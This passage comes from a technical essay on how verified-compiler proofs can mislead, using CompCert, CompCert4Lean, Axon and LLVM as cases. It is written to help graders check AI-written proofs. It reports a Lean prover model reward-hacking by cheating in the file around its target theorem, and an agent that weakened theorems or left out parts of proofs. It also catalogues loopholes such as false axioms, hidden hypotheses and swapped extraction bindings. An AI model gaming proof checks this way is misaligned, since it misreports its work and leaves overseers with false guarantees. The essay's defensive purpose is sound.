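Deleting the second rule leaves −7 / 2 without a value. In the case that blocked the proof, the condition "e has a value" now implies that x is not negative. Rounding down and rounding towards zero give the same result for such numbers, so the proof succeeds. The compiler still turns −7 / 2 into code that leaves −4, and the theorem's wording is unchanged. A compiler that translated −7 / 2 into *push 1000* would also satisfy the theorem. Any code for −7 / 2 + 10 would satisfy it too, because an expression has no value if one of its parts has none.

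The previous section's checks against empty theorems do not catch this. The source semantics is still deterministic, since removing a rule cannot create a second result. The compiler still produces code for every expression. The compiler that always emits *push 0* still fails on the number 1, and 2 + 6 / 3 still gives 4.

The original toy theorem has no such exemption, so it could not have been proved with this mistake present, because the code for −7 / 2 ends with a number that the source semantics does not allow. Axon's refinement theorem is strict in the same way. Its source language defines even the errors, so a missing source rule would normally break the proof. The drawback is that Axon's compiled code must include checks.

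### Undefined on purpose

C compilers avoid most of those checks, and a grader cannot reasonably ask for a C semantics with nothing undefined. *Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR* (Lobo, McIver and colleagues, 2026) gives the case for undefined behaviour in the internal language of an optimising compiler. Processors differ in what they do when a program shifts a number by more places than it has bits, and programming languages differ in how they handle an addition that overflows. If the internal language required one result, the compiler would have to add instructions for every processor or language that needs another. Undefined behaviour also lets one part of the compiler pass facts to the next, such as that a certain addition never overflows.

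Some operations cannot be defined at the level of the source program. *Triosecuris* (2026), a verified protection against speculative execution attacks, leaves the comparison of a code pointer with a number undefined because the result depends on where the compiler will place the code in memory, which is not yet known.

Programmers bear the consequences of such choices. Oh and Kim (2026) show a function that tests whether *offset + 10 < offset* and aborts if so. The programmer meant the test to catch an overflow, in which the sum wraps round to a negative number. ISO C leaves signed overflow undefined, so the compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the test as always false. A compiler that does this could still be proved correct against the ISO rules.

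CompCert's semantics defines the result of a signed overflow, so a correct compiler has to preserve a test that depends on it. Leroy lists null pointers and out-of-bounds accesses among the cases that are still undefined. The C standard also rules out expressions that both read and write the same variable, but Campbell notes that CompCert gives them a choice of possible results. CompCert's correctness theorem therefore covers some programs whose behaviour the standard leaves undefined.

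Whether a program is free of undefined behaviour thus depends on which semantics of C one uses, which matters when combining two proofs. If an engineer uses another tool to prove that a C program never goes wrong, the proof establishes this only for the semantics that tool uses. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes Gernot Heiser, lead designer of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, who argues against using CompCert partly because he could not be certain that its assumptions about C matched those in seL4's own proofs. He considers it safer to check the output of the ordinary compiler gcc.

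### Undefined by omission

CompCert's semantics has had gaps like the one left by the deleted division rule, though nobody put them there to get a proof through. Campbell wrote an executable version of CompCert's C semantics, proved it equivalent to the original, and tested it on ordinary programs. One program stores the address of a function in a variable and calls the function through that variable. The compiler handled this correctly, but the semantics did not, because a type check in its rule for calls was too strict. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about this program, which any C programmer would consider harmless. The fix was to use the compiler's own type check in the semantics and remove some steps from the proofs.

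A second omission hid a bug. In C, the expression *x ? a : b* gives a or b depending on x, and if a and b have different types, C converts the result to a common type. CompCert's rules required the chosen branch to have the same type as the whole expression, so in some mixed cases no rule applied. Campbell noticed this with an 8-bit and a 32-bit integer. The compiled code was still correct, because CompCert held both in 32-bit words. He then tried an integer and a floating-point number, which have different representations, and the compiler's front end mistranslated the expression. A later pass happened to reconstruct the types and stopped with an error, so the compiler produced no bad code. The proof of the front end had succeeded despite the bug because the semantics excluded the programs that would have exposed it.

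The same tests exposed other gaps. The semantics had no rule for some type conversions and did not initialize global variables to zero, although C requires this. It also left the comparison of two pointers undefined when one pointed just past the end of an array, although the standard explicitly permits such comparisons. That last gap was a deliberate limit of CompCert, but Campbell found no mention of it in the documentation.

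Monniaux and Boulmé report a later case in CompCert 3.10. A bitfield is a part of a C structure that occupies only a few bits, so several share one machine word. To write to a bitfield, CompCert loads the whole word, changes the relevant bits with shifts and logical operations, and stores the word back. If the word belongs to a local variable that the program has not yet initialised, it holds a special value called "undefined", and any shift or logical operation on that value gives "undefined" again. A program that writes 3 to such a bitfield and reads it back should get 3, but under the semantics it gets "undefined", and CompCert's reference interpreter stops with an error.

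The compiler still translated such programs correctly. But Monniaux and Boulmé point out that it might be possible to write a pass that replaces this "undefined" with an arbitrary number, and prove it correct. They know of no such pass in CompCert or its variants. A human would have little reason to write one. An agent that searches for faster code and relies mainly on the proof checker to catch errors might write one without noticing that anything was wrong. A full repair requires a memory model that records which individual bits are defined.

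### Undef and poison in LLVM

LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, Swift and Rust, has had years of trouble with two special values in its intermediate representation (IR), the language in which it optimises programs. Unlike immediate undefined behaviour, such as a division by zero, these values cause trouble only later. *Poison* results from events such as an overflow that the compiler has assumed won't happen, and it spreads to almost everything computed from it. *Undef*, which is mostly the content of uninitialised memory, stands for an arbitrary value that can differ each time the program uses it.

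This last property means that y + y can differ from 2 × y. If y is undef, 2 × y is always even, but y + y uses y twice, and the two uses may give 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Replacing 2 × y with y + y therefore allows a result that the original did not, and is a miscompilation by LLVM's own rules. Lobo and colleagues ran Alive2, a tool that checks LLVM's optimisations automatically, on LLVM's test suite and found 136 miscompilations. Of these, 25 would become correct optimisations if LLVM abolished undef.

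Undefined values in the program that goes into an optimisation give the compiler more freedom, but the proof has to rule out or account for any in the program that comes out. LLVM's developers knowingly accept some of the resulting errors. For example, if a variable holds x on one path through the program and is uninitialised on another, LLVM uses x for both. This was sound when undef was the only kind of undefined value, but it is unsound if x can be poison. LLVM still does it because the resulting code is faster.

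LLVM writes bitfields much as CompCert does. The method is correct in LLVM because a program can set some bits of an undef word while the rest stay undef. Poison would spread to the whole word, as CompCert's "undefined" does. So LLVM must handle bitfields another way before it can treat uninitialised memory as poison and remove undef. Lobo and colleagues propose a load instruction that replaces poison bits with arbitrary but fixed values and leaves the other bits unchanged.

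A missing rule in one of a compiler's intermediate languages does less harm than one in its source language, because each intermediate language is the output of one pass as well as the input of the next. If CompCert's C semantics were sound but an intermediate language lacked a rule, the proof for the pass that produces that language would fail, since it would have to show that no well-defined C program leads to the missing case. For the theorem about the whole compiler, a grader can therefore concentrate on C when looking for excess undefined behaviour. For a theorem about a single optimisation, the intermediate language is the source language and needs the same check.

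Language models have begun to write proofs of exactly this smaller kind. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, present Trivet, which takes a piece of LLVM code before and after an optimisation and asks GPT-5.5 for a Lean proof that the second refines the first. For every input, the definition of refinement distinguishes three outcomes of the original code:

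- If it triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the new code may do anything.
- If it returns poison, the new code may return anything but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
- If it returns a proper value, the new code must return the same value.

Trivet splits the proof this way, handling the undefined cases with a fixed procedure and leaving the model to prove that the values agree and that the new code introduces no undefined behaviour. The model may not change the two pieces of code or the theorem. Tested on 74 valid and 74 invalid optimisations, Trivet proved all the valid ones and refuted 73 of the invalid ones. One valid example replaces the test *(x / y) · y ≤ x*, for unsigned numbers, with *true*. Alive2 gave no answer for 32-bit numbers within two hours, while Trivet found a proof in under six minutes. The replacement is valid for y = 0 only because division by zero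 is undefined behaviour.

The kernel checks such proofs, but how much they establish still depends on how much the original code leaves undefined. If a function triggers undefined behaviour on every input, any replacement is correct, as the project proposal *[GSoC 2024] Remove undefined behavior from tests* explains. According to the developer forum post *Please don't use undef in tests (part 2)*, about a third of LLVM's tests trigger undefined behaviour, so Alive2 cannot tell whether the optimisations in them are right. Trivet's input states the conditions under which an optimisation applies as assumptions inside the original code, and breaking an assumption also counts as undefined behaviour. An assumption that no input satisfies would therefore make every replacement valid.

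Trivet also omits undef, on the ground that LLVM has deprecated it. An optimisation whose only fault is mishandling undef would therefore pass. LLVM's *[llubi] Add support for undef values (#205602)*, a change to one of LLVM's own tools, notes that undef is still widely used between compiler stages.

*Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha, 2026) makes a similar exclusion but lets the user switch it off. Its tool removes array bounds checks after proving that they can never fail. If an array's stored length were poison, a loop limit and a bounds check derived from that length could use different values, and the proof would fail. By default, the tool therefore assumes that the caller supplies properly defined memory. This assumption is reasonable for safe code in Julia, Swift and Rust, which always initialise array lengths.

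### Finding the missing rules

Tests of a compiler do not reveal gaps in its source semantics. The call through a function pointer compiled and ran correctly even though the semantics had no rule for it. CompCert4Lean's large test campaign would also miss such gaps, because it compares the port with CompCert and never runs a whole program through the Lean version of the C semantics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if a rule in that semantics made too many programs undefined, none of their test results would change. They also screen test programs for undefined behaviour using run-time checks from GCC and Clang instead of the Lean definitions.

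The port's protection against this fault is that AI reviewers compared the Lean definitions with the Rocq originals. In the first round, they found rules that were missing some of their conditions. Dropping a condition makes a semantics too permissive and adding one makes more programs undefined, and both mistakes are easy to make in a translation of this size. As long as the port behaves like CompCert, a missing rule would weaken the theorem without making the compiler any worse. It becomes dangerous when agents start to change the compiler, because the theorem is then the main guarantee for the new code.

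Running the semantics on test programs would expose such a rule. The grader needs an executable version of the semantics, a proof that it matches the version in the theorem, and a collection of programs known to be well defined. Each program either finishes with the expected result or stops because no rule applies. The number that stop is a rough measure of how much of the language the theorem leaves uncovered. A program may stop because it is undefined after all, because the semantics excludes it on purpose, or because a rule is missing, so each case needs an explanation.

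The results depend heavily on the choice of test programs. Csmith, a generator of random C programs, is designed to produce only well-defined ones, but it uses a narrow range of C's features. Campbell found no faults using the randomly generated code. The mixed-type conditional came from the fixed support code that Csmith adds to each program. GCC's "torture" tests, written to test corner cases of the language, uncovered much more. Many of them use GCC's own extensions or features that CompCert doesn't support, so a high number of rejected programs doesn't by itself show that the semantics is bad.

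A second semantics helps to sort the rejected programs. *An Executable Formal Semantics of C with Applications* (Ellison and Rosu, 2012) presents one that was built independently of CompCert and passes 99.2 percent of 776 programs from the GCC torture tests. A program that runs in the reference semantics but stops in the one under examination is worth checking closely. For a port such as CompCert4Lean, the obvious reference is CompCert's own interpreter, and any disagreement with it would be either a translation error or a deliberate change.

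No reference settles every case. Cuoq (2011), in *CompCert gets a safe interpreter mode*, observes that all such tools involve difficult choices about what to accept, because few real C programs keep strictly to the standard. He once found a supposedly portable routine for copying memory that began by moving a pointer back by one, which is undefined if the pointer is at the start of its block. A semantics that rejects this routine follows the standard, but proving a compiler correct against that semantics guarantees nothing about how the compiled routine will behave.

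Theorems can do part of the work of the tests. For the toy language, the grader can ask for a proof of the following statement:

    if e₁ has a value and e₂ yields a number other than 0, then e₁ / e₂ has a value

If the rule for negative numbers is missing, no such proof exists. The statement makes division by zero the only undefined case of division, and anyone can read it without studying the rules. Trivet takes a similar approach to LLVM, naming nine constructs that can produce undefined behaviour and giving the exact condition for each. The list for all of C would be long, but an agent can write the proofs, so a person has to judge only the list.

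The collection of programs is also worth testing. The grader deletes one rule from a copy of the semantics and runs the collection again. If the number of rejected programs stays the same, the collection does not test that rule, so a clean result is no evidence that the semantics includes it. In the toy language, running −7 / 2 would be enough to reveal the missing rule, which a thousand sums and divisions of positive numbers would not do.

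## Axioms, admitted lemmas and hidden assumptions

A missing rule in the semantics exempts some programs from the theorem, but a false axiom invalidates it for all of them, because anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that a wrong compiler is correct.

### One false axiom

In Rocq, a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves. An axiom declares that an object of some type exists, without giving one. Monniaux and Boulmé show how small a slip can do the damage. Suppose a developer wants a constant that someone will set later, means to declare it as a natural number below 10, and leaves out a digit:

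    Axiom size : { n : nat | n < 0 }

An object of this type consists of a number n and a proof that n is below 0. Rocq can prove in one line that no natural number is below 0. Together, such an object and that proof give a proof of *False*, the proposition that should have no proof, and any other proposition follows from it. The toy compiler that turns every expression into *push 0* now has a correctness proof that doesn't refer to the compiler. The safeguards from the earlier sections also stop working, because totality, the worked example 2 + 6 / 3 and the theorem that the wrong compiler fails all become provable, and so do their negations.

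Monniaux and Boulmé's remedy is to prove, as an ordinary lemma, that the declared object can exist:

    Axiom size : { n : nat | n < 10 }
    Lemma size_can_exist : { n : nat | n < 10 }      (proof: take n = 0)

Nobody could prove the lemma with the mistyped version. The same method works for larger interfaces. CompCert-KVX, a variant of CompCert for another processor, describes one of its components only by axioms and includes several implementations that satisfy them.

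The lemma has to cover all the axioms at once, because axioms that are harmless separately can contradict each other. For example, no number satisfies both "size is below 10" and "size is above 20". A consistent axiom can also assume part of what the author was supposed to prove, as would an axiom stating that the division case of the toy proof holds, even if the case does hold. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) makes the general point that, in tests for AI provers, any solver can "prove" a goal by citing an axiom that states it, if the file or anything it imports contains one.

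### Axioms of logic and axioms of a project

Most large developments use a few axioms that add ordinary mathematical reasoning to the proof assistant's basic logic. CompCert uses these:

- excluded middle: every statement is either true or false;
- functional extensionality: two functions that agree on every input are equal;
- proof irrelevance: it makes no difference which proof of a statement one has.

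Logicians have shown that these axioms do not introduce a contradiction by building a model of Rocq's logic within set theory in which all of them hold. Wang and colleagues list a fourth axiom, indefinite description, for the version of CompCert they ported. It turns a proof that something exists into a particular example of it.

Whether even such axioms are safe depends on the logic they are added to. Monniaux and Boulmé recall that an older form of Rocq's logic turned out to be incompatible with the combination of excluded middle and certain forms of the axiom of choice. A command-line option still selects that older form, but they think it unlikely that anyone would exploit such a paradox by accident.

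Lean's three usual axioms are *propext* (two statements that imply each other are equal), *Classical.choice* (one can pick an element from any type that has one) and *Quot.sound* (when one groups related objects together, they count as equal). A grader should check for these three by name, because "standard axioms only" could also mean all seven axioms that Lean's manual counts as standard.

The axiom *Lean.trustCompiler* appears when a proof settles a calculation by running compiled code instead of having the kernel work it out. The proof then depends on Lean's own compiler and on every faster function that a library substitutes for the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that bugs in this machinery have led to proofs of *False*. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* nevertheless describes some uses as generally trustworthy, such as those in the well-vetted tactic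 *bv_decide*. Compiler proofs routinely need the facts about fixed-width integers that this tactic proves, so a grader may well find the axiom in honest work.

No logician has studied an axiom about one project's own functions or machine, so the grader needs a reason to believe it and, wherever possible, an existence lemma. The next section covers the further problems that axioms standing for external code raise when the compiler runs.

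### Admitted lemmas

An admitted lemma is an axiom that began as a lemma. Suppose the proof for the toy compiler has this structure:

    compiler_correct    uses    addition_case, division_case
    division_case       uses    halving_lemma
    halving_lemma       proof left out

Lean puts a double blue check mark next to *compiler_correct* because the kernel has accepted its proof on the basis of the lemmas it cites. The missing proof is two steps down the chain of lemmas and may be in another file. The command *#print axioms compiler_correct* follows the whole chain and lists *sorryAx*, the axiom Lean uses for every omitted proof, but it does not name the unproved lemma, so someone still has to search for it. Rocq's *Print Assumptions* lists the unproved lemma, *halving_lemma*, by name with its statement. If a theorem depends on nothing unproved, Rocq prints "Closed under the global context".

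A false admitted lemma can undermine more of a proof than the step it appears to support. Suppose *halving_lemma* states that halving a number and rounding down gives the same result as halving it and rounding towards zero. For −7, this means that −4 equals −3, and from that contradiction one can prove the whole theorem for any compiler. An honest author who used the lemma only for division would still have a sound argument about addition, but the dependency listing cannot show this.

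In CompCert4Lean, four recorded proof obligations about converting between floating-point formats turned out to be false for the translated code. Converting 1.0 from single to double precision and then to an integer gave 0. The agents proved the negations of the four statements, which led to a repair of the conversion functions. If anyone had admitted the four lemmas to finish the build, the project would have contained both a statement and its refutation.

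Ordinary compilation usually gives a warning when a proof is missing, but not always. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a proof of a 1997 Putnam competition problem by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. The proof had a base case, an inductive step and a final assembly, and it compiled. However, a bug in one of Lean's search tactics had closed the goal in the inductive step without proving it. The axiom listing showed *sorryAx* next to the three usual axioms. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the same bug affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

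### What a clean listing leaves out

A dependency listing covers what a proof takes from its surroundings. Anything that the theorem itself assumes is part of the statement and does not appear. Moving the false lemma into the statement is enough to clean up the toy listing:

    theorem compiler_correct (h : halving_lemma's statement) : ...

This version openly states that the compiler is correct *if* the lemma holds, and it introduces no inconsistency. But the condition can never be met, so the theorem is vacuous, and the listing shows nothing.

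In a large development, the extra hypothesis may not appear where the theorem is stated. Both Rocq and Lean let an author declare variables and assumptions once, at the top of a section, and then add them to the theorems in that section. In Rocq, *Print Assumptions* lists them while the section is open, but once it closes they become hypotheses of the theorems that used them and are no longer listed. Rocq modules can also take other modules as parameters, and a theorem proved inside such a module holds only if the required parameters can be supplied. The commands *Check* and *About* print a theorem's full type, so a grader should read that rather than the statement in the source file.

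Type classes also hide assumptions. A type class is a named bundle of operations, often with laws the operations must obey, and the proof assistant finds a suitable instance automatically. If a class called *Machine* includes the law "every instruction preserves the stack below it", a theorem about any *Machine* assumes that law, though the reader may see only the word *Machine* in square brackets.

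CompCert4Lean shows that the mechanism can also drop assumptions. One theorem about floating-point numbers assumed that the precision was positive and smaller than the maximum exponent. In the Lean translation, both conditions were instances local to a section, and Lean left them out because the theorem's statement did not mention them explicitly. The agents found a counterexample with precision 2 and maximum exponent 1, and restored the conditions. A missing hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, so the proof usually cannot be finished, but an extra one weakens the theorem without making the proof fail.

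The main theorem of CompCert4Lean also has assumptions of this kind, for good reasons. It fixes a configuration, some interface parameters and certain certificates. It also assumes the same description of what calls to external functions do for both the C program and the assembly program. A listing of axioms includes none of this. A grader can expose much of it by asking for a final theorem about one concrete compiler, with every parameter that the author controls filled in. If some required law is false for the real machine model, nobody can state that theorem without an axiom or an admitted lemma, which the listing will show.

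An axiom listing also doesn't reveal bad definitions. The first review of CompCert4Lean found 1,091 statements that the translation had reduced to *True*. A proof of *True* needs no axioms, so the listings for those theorems would have shown none. Lean's arithmetic can also hide errors. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so a source rule for division that omits the condition "y is not zero" silently lets 1 / 0 yield 0. Similarly, it defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote automatic checks for such hazards and ran them on about 10,000 formal problem statements used to test AI provers. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they produced a machine-checked certificate of a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses.

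In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) described the listing command as user-interface code that might have bugs, and proposed that a separate tool compute the axioms from exported proofs. He wanted the tool to report which axioms each declaration uses, rather than only forbid axioms, because some have legitimate uses.

### Checks that someone has switched off

Both proof assistants have settings, meant for debugging or experiments, that turn off part of the checking. Rocq normally accepts a recursive function only if it can verify that the recursion ends. Without that rule, a function that calls itself forever can pass as a proof of any statement, including *False*. *Print Assumptions* lists uses of this and several similar disabled checks, even though they involve no axiom. *coqchk*, a separate program that rechecks compiled files, also lists them, and Monniaux and Boulmé report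 that it finds none in CompCert.

The contents of the listing can also depend on a flag. According to Rocq's manual, turning on *Printing All Assumptions* extends the listing to changes in the logic under which each imported file was originally checked. A definition checked under the older form of the logic mentioned above is then marked as such, even after it is imported into a project that uses the current form.

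In Lean, a debugging option can skip the kernel, and code that runs during compilation can add theorems that the kernel never checked. Listing the axioms does not protect against this. The tool *lean4checker* reads the stored proofs and runs them through the kernel again. It still assumes that the stored files are well formed, and building a hostile project can compromise the computer before any check begins. For hostile projects, the Lean Language Reference recommends *comparator*, which builds the submission in an isolated environment, replays the proof outside it and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy. Neither tool can check a proof that relies on compiled code through *Lean.trustCompiler*.

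### Two inventories

Rinard's breakdown of Axon's 38,188 lines of Lean includes six lines of axioms and seven of opaque constants, all for floating-point arithmetic. Lean hides the definition of an opaque constant from proofs and accepts the constant only if its type has at least one member, so Monniaux and Boulmé's existence check is built in. Opaque constants do not appear in a listing of axioms.

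According to Rinard, the axioms state that floating-point operations in the source language are identical to the machine's, and that addition gives the same result in either order. Axioms of this form cannot contradict each other, because both would be true if every floating-point operation returned zero. For the same reason, they require very little of the operations. As with addition in the toy compiler, the proof depends only on both sides agreeing, and here the axioms assume that agreement.

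The axiom about addition is also riskier than it looks. Floating-point formats include "not a number" values, or NaNs, which carry extra bits. Because a C program can observe those bits, Wang and colleagues had to model how x86 processors determine which operand's NaN becomes the result. If both operands are NaNs, swapping them can change the result. This matters for Axon only if its semantics distinguishes one NaN from another. By contrast, the known mismatch in Axon's combined multiply-and-add instruction is in the definitions, so listing the axioms would not reveal it.

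CompCert4Lean has no axioms of its own. Wang and colleagues traced the dependencies of 75,348 declarations and found only the axioms *propext*, *Classical.choice* and *Quot.sound*. Throughout the work, the system accepted an agent's proof only if it proved exactly the required statement, left existing definitions unchanged and used no axiom beyond these three. This is strong evidence that the main theorem doesn't depend on any admitted lemma.

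CompCert4Lean's floating-point arithmetic still rests on an unproved assumption. The port uses definitions where Axon uses axioms. For addition, multiplication and several other operations, it uses a model from Lean's core library, whereas CompCert uses a Rocq library called Flocq. Wang and colleagues found no theorem in the port relating Lean's model to Flocq, and say that tests are the only evidence that these operations agree. The audit of the 75,348 declarations would have reported an axiom but does not report definitions, so a count of zero axioms does not mean that nothing is assumed. Definitions are still better than axioms here, because one can run them and compare their results with a processor's.

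### The argument from honest authors

The checker may have bugs too. Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate that people have found an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq, and the best-known ones allowed a proof of *False*. They consider the risk tolerable for CompCert because its designers would not deliberately write code to trigger such a bug. A bug triggered by accident would do harm only if the code looked innocent to anyone reading the source and the bug let the designers justify a wrong optimisation that applied too rarely for tests to catch.

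Monniaux and Boulmé found no problems in CompCert's verified parts and none caused by its axioms. Most of the bugs they describe were in the unverified code that expands and prints assembly instructions. They conclude that academics spend too much effort on removing axioms and too little on checking the model of the machine.

The argument depends on what the author is trying to do, and an AI prover may have been trained on the single goal of getting proofs accepted. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes what happened to one such model, from the Chinese company Meituan. During reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats whatever earns a reward, its success rate suddenly shot up around the 80th training step. The reward required that Lean accept the file and that the target theorem be unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. The developers then wrote a stricter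 inspection that looked for cheating in the rest of the file, repaired the reward and resumed training from that step. They compared the two versions on 1,024 training problems:

| | Trained with the flawed reward | Trained with the repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| and the target theorem is unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| and the stricter inspection finds no cheating | 286 | 499 |

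713 of the first model's 999 apparent successes failed the inspection. Training reinforced whatever was rewarded, which can explain these failures without any intent to deceive. Repairing the reward did not eliminate the behaviour, since 203 of the second model's 702 apparent successes also failed.

These loopholes were in the procedure around Lean, and the experiment did not show a model breaking the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further and predict that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. Their best example is the search-tactic bug, which affected a handful of proofs. The Lean Language Reference cautiously groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones.

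The agents that wrote Axon and CompCert4Lean are general coding models working under instructions, and their record is mixed when a proof will not go through. CompCert4Lean's agents refuted the false conversion lemmas instead of forcing a proof, whereas Axon's agent sometimes weakened a theorem or left out part of a difficult proof. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a false lemma is accepted. Suppose each attempt to prove a false lemma has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a flaw that lets a bad proof through. After 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 63 percent. CompCert4Lean used more than 12,000 worker sessions, but these were spread over thousands of lemmas, nearly all of them true. A bad proof of a true lemma does not harm the compiler, so the risk comes mainly from the few false ones.

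Monniaux and Boulmé's other two barriers are also weaker here. Nobody reads most of these proofs, so an odd-looking one could go unnoticed. Tests are also less likely to catch the error than one might hope. Rinard describes using tests to remove the common bugs early and proofs to find the obscure ones that remain. A lemma that is still false when the proof work starts will therefore tend to concern a rare case, where a false proof would be hardest to notice.

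A grader of an AI-written proof should therefore recheck the finished proof outside the agent's control instead of assuming the agent is honest. This removes most of the risk with little extra work, but a bug in the kernel could still let a bad proof through. If a second, independently written kernel also checked the proof, a bad proof would pass only if both kernels shared the bug. According to the Lean Language Reference, *comparator* so far uses only the official kernel.

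## From the proved function to the program that runs

Rechecking a proof outside the agent's control confirms that the theorem holds for a function inside the proof assistant, but people run a binary file. An agent can change much of what lies between that function and the binary without breaking the proof or altering its list of axioms.

### A C file's path through CompCert

The table follows one C file from text to executable. "Proved" means that a theorem covers every output of the step. "Checked" means that a program examines each output. "Trusted" means that the user depends on the code being right.

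| Step | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Inserts included files and expands macros | Trusted |
| Lexing and pre-parsing | Splits the text into words and decides which names stand for types | Trusted |
| Parsing | Builds a syntax tree | Proved against the grammar |
| Elaboration | Finds the declaration that each name refers to and adds types | Trusted |
| Type checking | Checks those types again | Proved |
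| Compilation passes | Turn the C tree into an assembly tree | Proved, with a checked register allocator |
| Expansion and printing | Replaces pseudo-instructions and writes assembly text | Trusted |
| Assembling and linking | Produces the executable file | Trusted, though a separate tool can check it on PowerPC |

According to *The structure of CompCert*, by AbsInt, the company that sells the compiler, a parser generator produces the parser and a Rocq proof that it is correct. But a grammar alone doesn't determine what the C line `T * x;` means. The line declares `x` as a pointer if `T` names a type, and otherwise multiplies `T` by `x`. CompCert uses an unverified pre-parser to determine which meaning applies.

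Monniaux and Boulmé describe a bug in how CompCert's elaboration handled scope. A program had a global array t of three characters. In main, one line declared a local array t of four characters and then an array s of the same size as t. C requires s to have four characters, because the local t is already in scope. CompCert used the global t and gave s three. The theorem still held, because the proved passes correctly compiled a tree that already contained the wrong size.

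After compilation, CompCert passes its assembly text to an ordinary assembler and linker, such as those of GCC. AbsInt's tool Valex disassembles the functions in the finished executable and matches their instructions against CompCert's assembly tree. It also compares the sizes and initial values of variables. Because the comparison starts from the tree, it also covers the printing of the assembly text. A research version, CompCertELF, replaces the ordinary assembler with a verified one for x86.

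The finished program also needs a C library. CompCert treats most library calls as external events, but its semantics defines *malloc*, the function that allocates memory, as always succeeding. A verified optimisation could therefore delete a program's check for running out of memory, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that does.

### Extraction to OCaml

Rocq evaluates the proved passes slowly, so CompCert's build extracts them to OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and compiles the result with hand-written OCaml code. Extraction mostly prints the same function in a different syntax, but it has to do more where the two languages differ.

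Extraction deletes proofs. A Rocq function may take a proof as one of its arguments, as in this division function:

    in Rocq:     safe_div (x y : nat) (h : y ≠ 0) : nat
    in OCaml:    safe_div x y

The argument h is a proof that y is not zero. The number the function computes cannot depend on h, so extraction removes h from the OCaml version. This is harmless when extracted functions call each other, because every caller in Rocq had to supply the proof. But hand-written OCaml code can call *safe_div 4 0*, and OCaml's type checker will accept it.

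Extraction also inserts unsafe casts. In Rocq, a function can return a number for some inputs and a truth value for others, and its type states which inputs give which. The OCaml code that the extractor writes cannot express such a type, so the extractor wraps the result in *Obj.magic*, which makes OCaml accept a value as having any type. OCaml's type checker normally rules out memory corruption, but it cannot check these casts, so a bug in the extractor could in theory corrupt the compiler's memory.

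Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that could make CompCert miscompile. They think it unlikely that such a generic translation would produce code that compiles, passes tests and is occasionally wrong. But they note that CompCert is perhaps the only major project to use the extractor, which means few other users would have run into its bugs.

### Constants bound to hand-written code

A developer can tell the extractor to use given OCaml code for a Rocq constant. CompCert does this to call algorithms that are faster or easier to write in OCaml. According to Rocq's manual, the extractor copies the code into its output, and the user is responsible for making sure that it even has the right type.

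The axiom *size* from the previous section, a number below 10, passes the existence check, but the developer can still bind it to 11 because extraction deletes the proof of the bound and leaves a plain number. Code that relies on the bound may then reach a branch proved impossible. The extractor turns such branches into assertions that always fail, so the program crashes, which Monniaux and Boulmé consider better than output that contradicts a theorem. In their example of the worse outcome, an axiom states that a function returns at least 3, the OCaml code returns 0, and a test that Rocq proves true evaluates to false.

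CompCert contains no axioms about how its OCaml functions behave, so it avoids this kind of mismatch. A grader can look for such axioms in the dependency listing. But the same extraction command also accepts constants that already have a definition, and the listing doesn't show that they have been replaced. An agent trying to speed up the toy compiler could bind *compile* to a hand-written OCaml function. The theorem would still be about the Rocq definition, which the binary would no longer contain. A grader therefore has to read every extraction command in the project.

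Bindings for types need the same care. Rocq's natural numbers have no upper limit, but OCaml's built-in integers have one. If a developer maps the former to the latter for speed, the proved fact that n + 1 is greater than n no longer holds at the largest integer. According to Rocq's manual, preventing this overflow is the user's responsibility.

### Equations that hold in Rocq and fail at run time

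A binding can cause trouble even when no axiom describes the function's behaviour. Monniaux and Boulmé bind a Rocq function to a counter. In the simplified version below, is a dummy argument and =? tests whether two numbers are equal:

    Axiom f : unit → nat
    Extract Constant f => (OCaml code that adds 1 to a counter and returns it)

    Definition z := (f =? f)
    Lemma z_true : z = true

The lemma is easy to prove because both sides of the test are the same expression, f, and every number equals itself. But when the extracted program runs, the first call returns 1 and the second returns 2, so z is false. The axiom introduces no contradiction into Rocq, since many functions have the type of f. The mismatch arises because a function in Rocq always gives the same result for the same argument, and the OCaml code does not.

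The other example is more tempting in practice. Compilers often compare large tree-shaped data structures, for instance to see whether an analysis has stopped changing. A full comparison takes longest when the trees are equal. OCaml offers a shortcut called pointer equality, which tests whether two values lie at the same memory address. If they do, they must be equal. A developer might declare it in Rocq like this:

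    Axiom phys_eq : nat → nat → bool
    Axiom phys_eq_sound : if phys_eq x y = true then x = y

    Definition x := 1
    Definition y := 1
    Lemma same : phys_eq x x = phys_eq x y

The lemma holds because x and y are both 1, so Rocq can replace one with the other. In the running program, x and y are separate copies at different addresses, so the left side is true and the right side is false. The axiom *phys_eq_sound* is correct for ordinary data. The error is in the type of *phys_eq*, which implies that the result depends only on the two numbers.

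CompCert could in principle have this problem, because it calls its register allocator as if it were a pure function. The allocator changes some global variables as it runs, so it might return different results for the same program. Monniaux and Boulmé think it unlikely that CompCert calls the allocator twice and relies on the results being equal, though they add that this is not obvious.

It would be an easy mistake for anyone, human or agent, who edits such a compiler. Suppose *alloc* is an untrusted allocator and *check* tests its answer:

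    if check(p, alloc(p)) then OK(rewrite(p, alloc(p))) else Error

    let a = alloc(p) in
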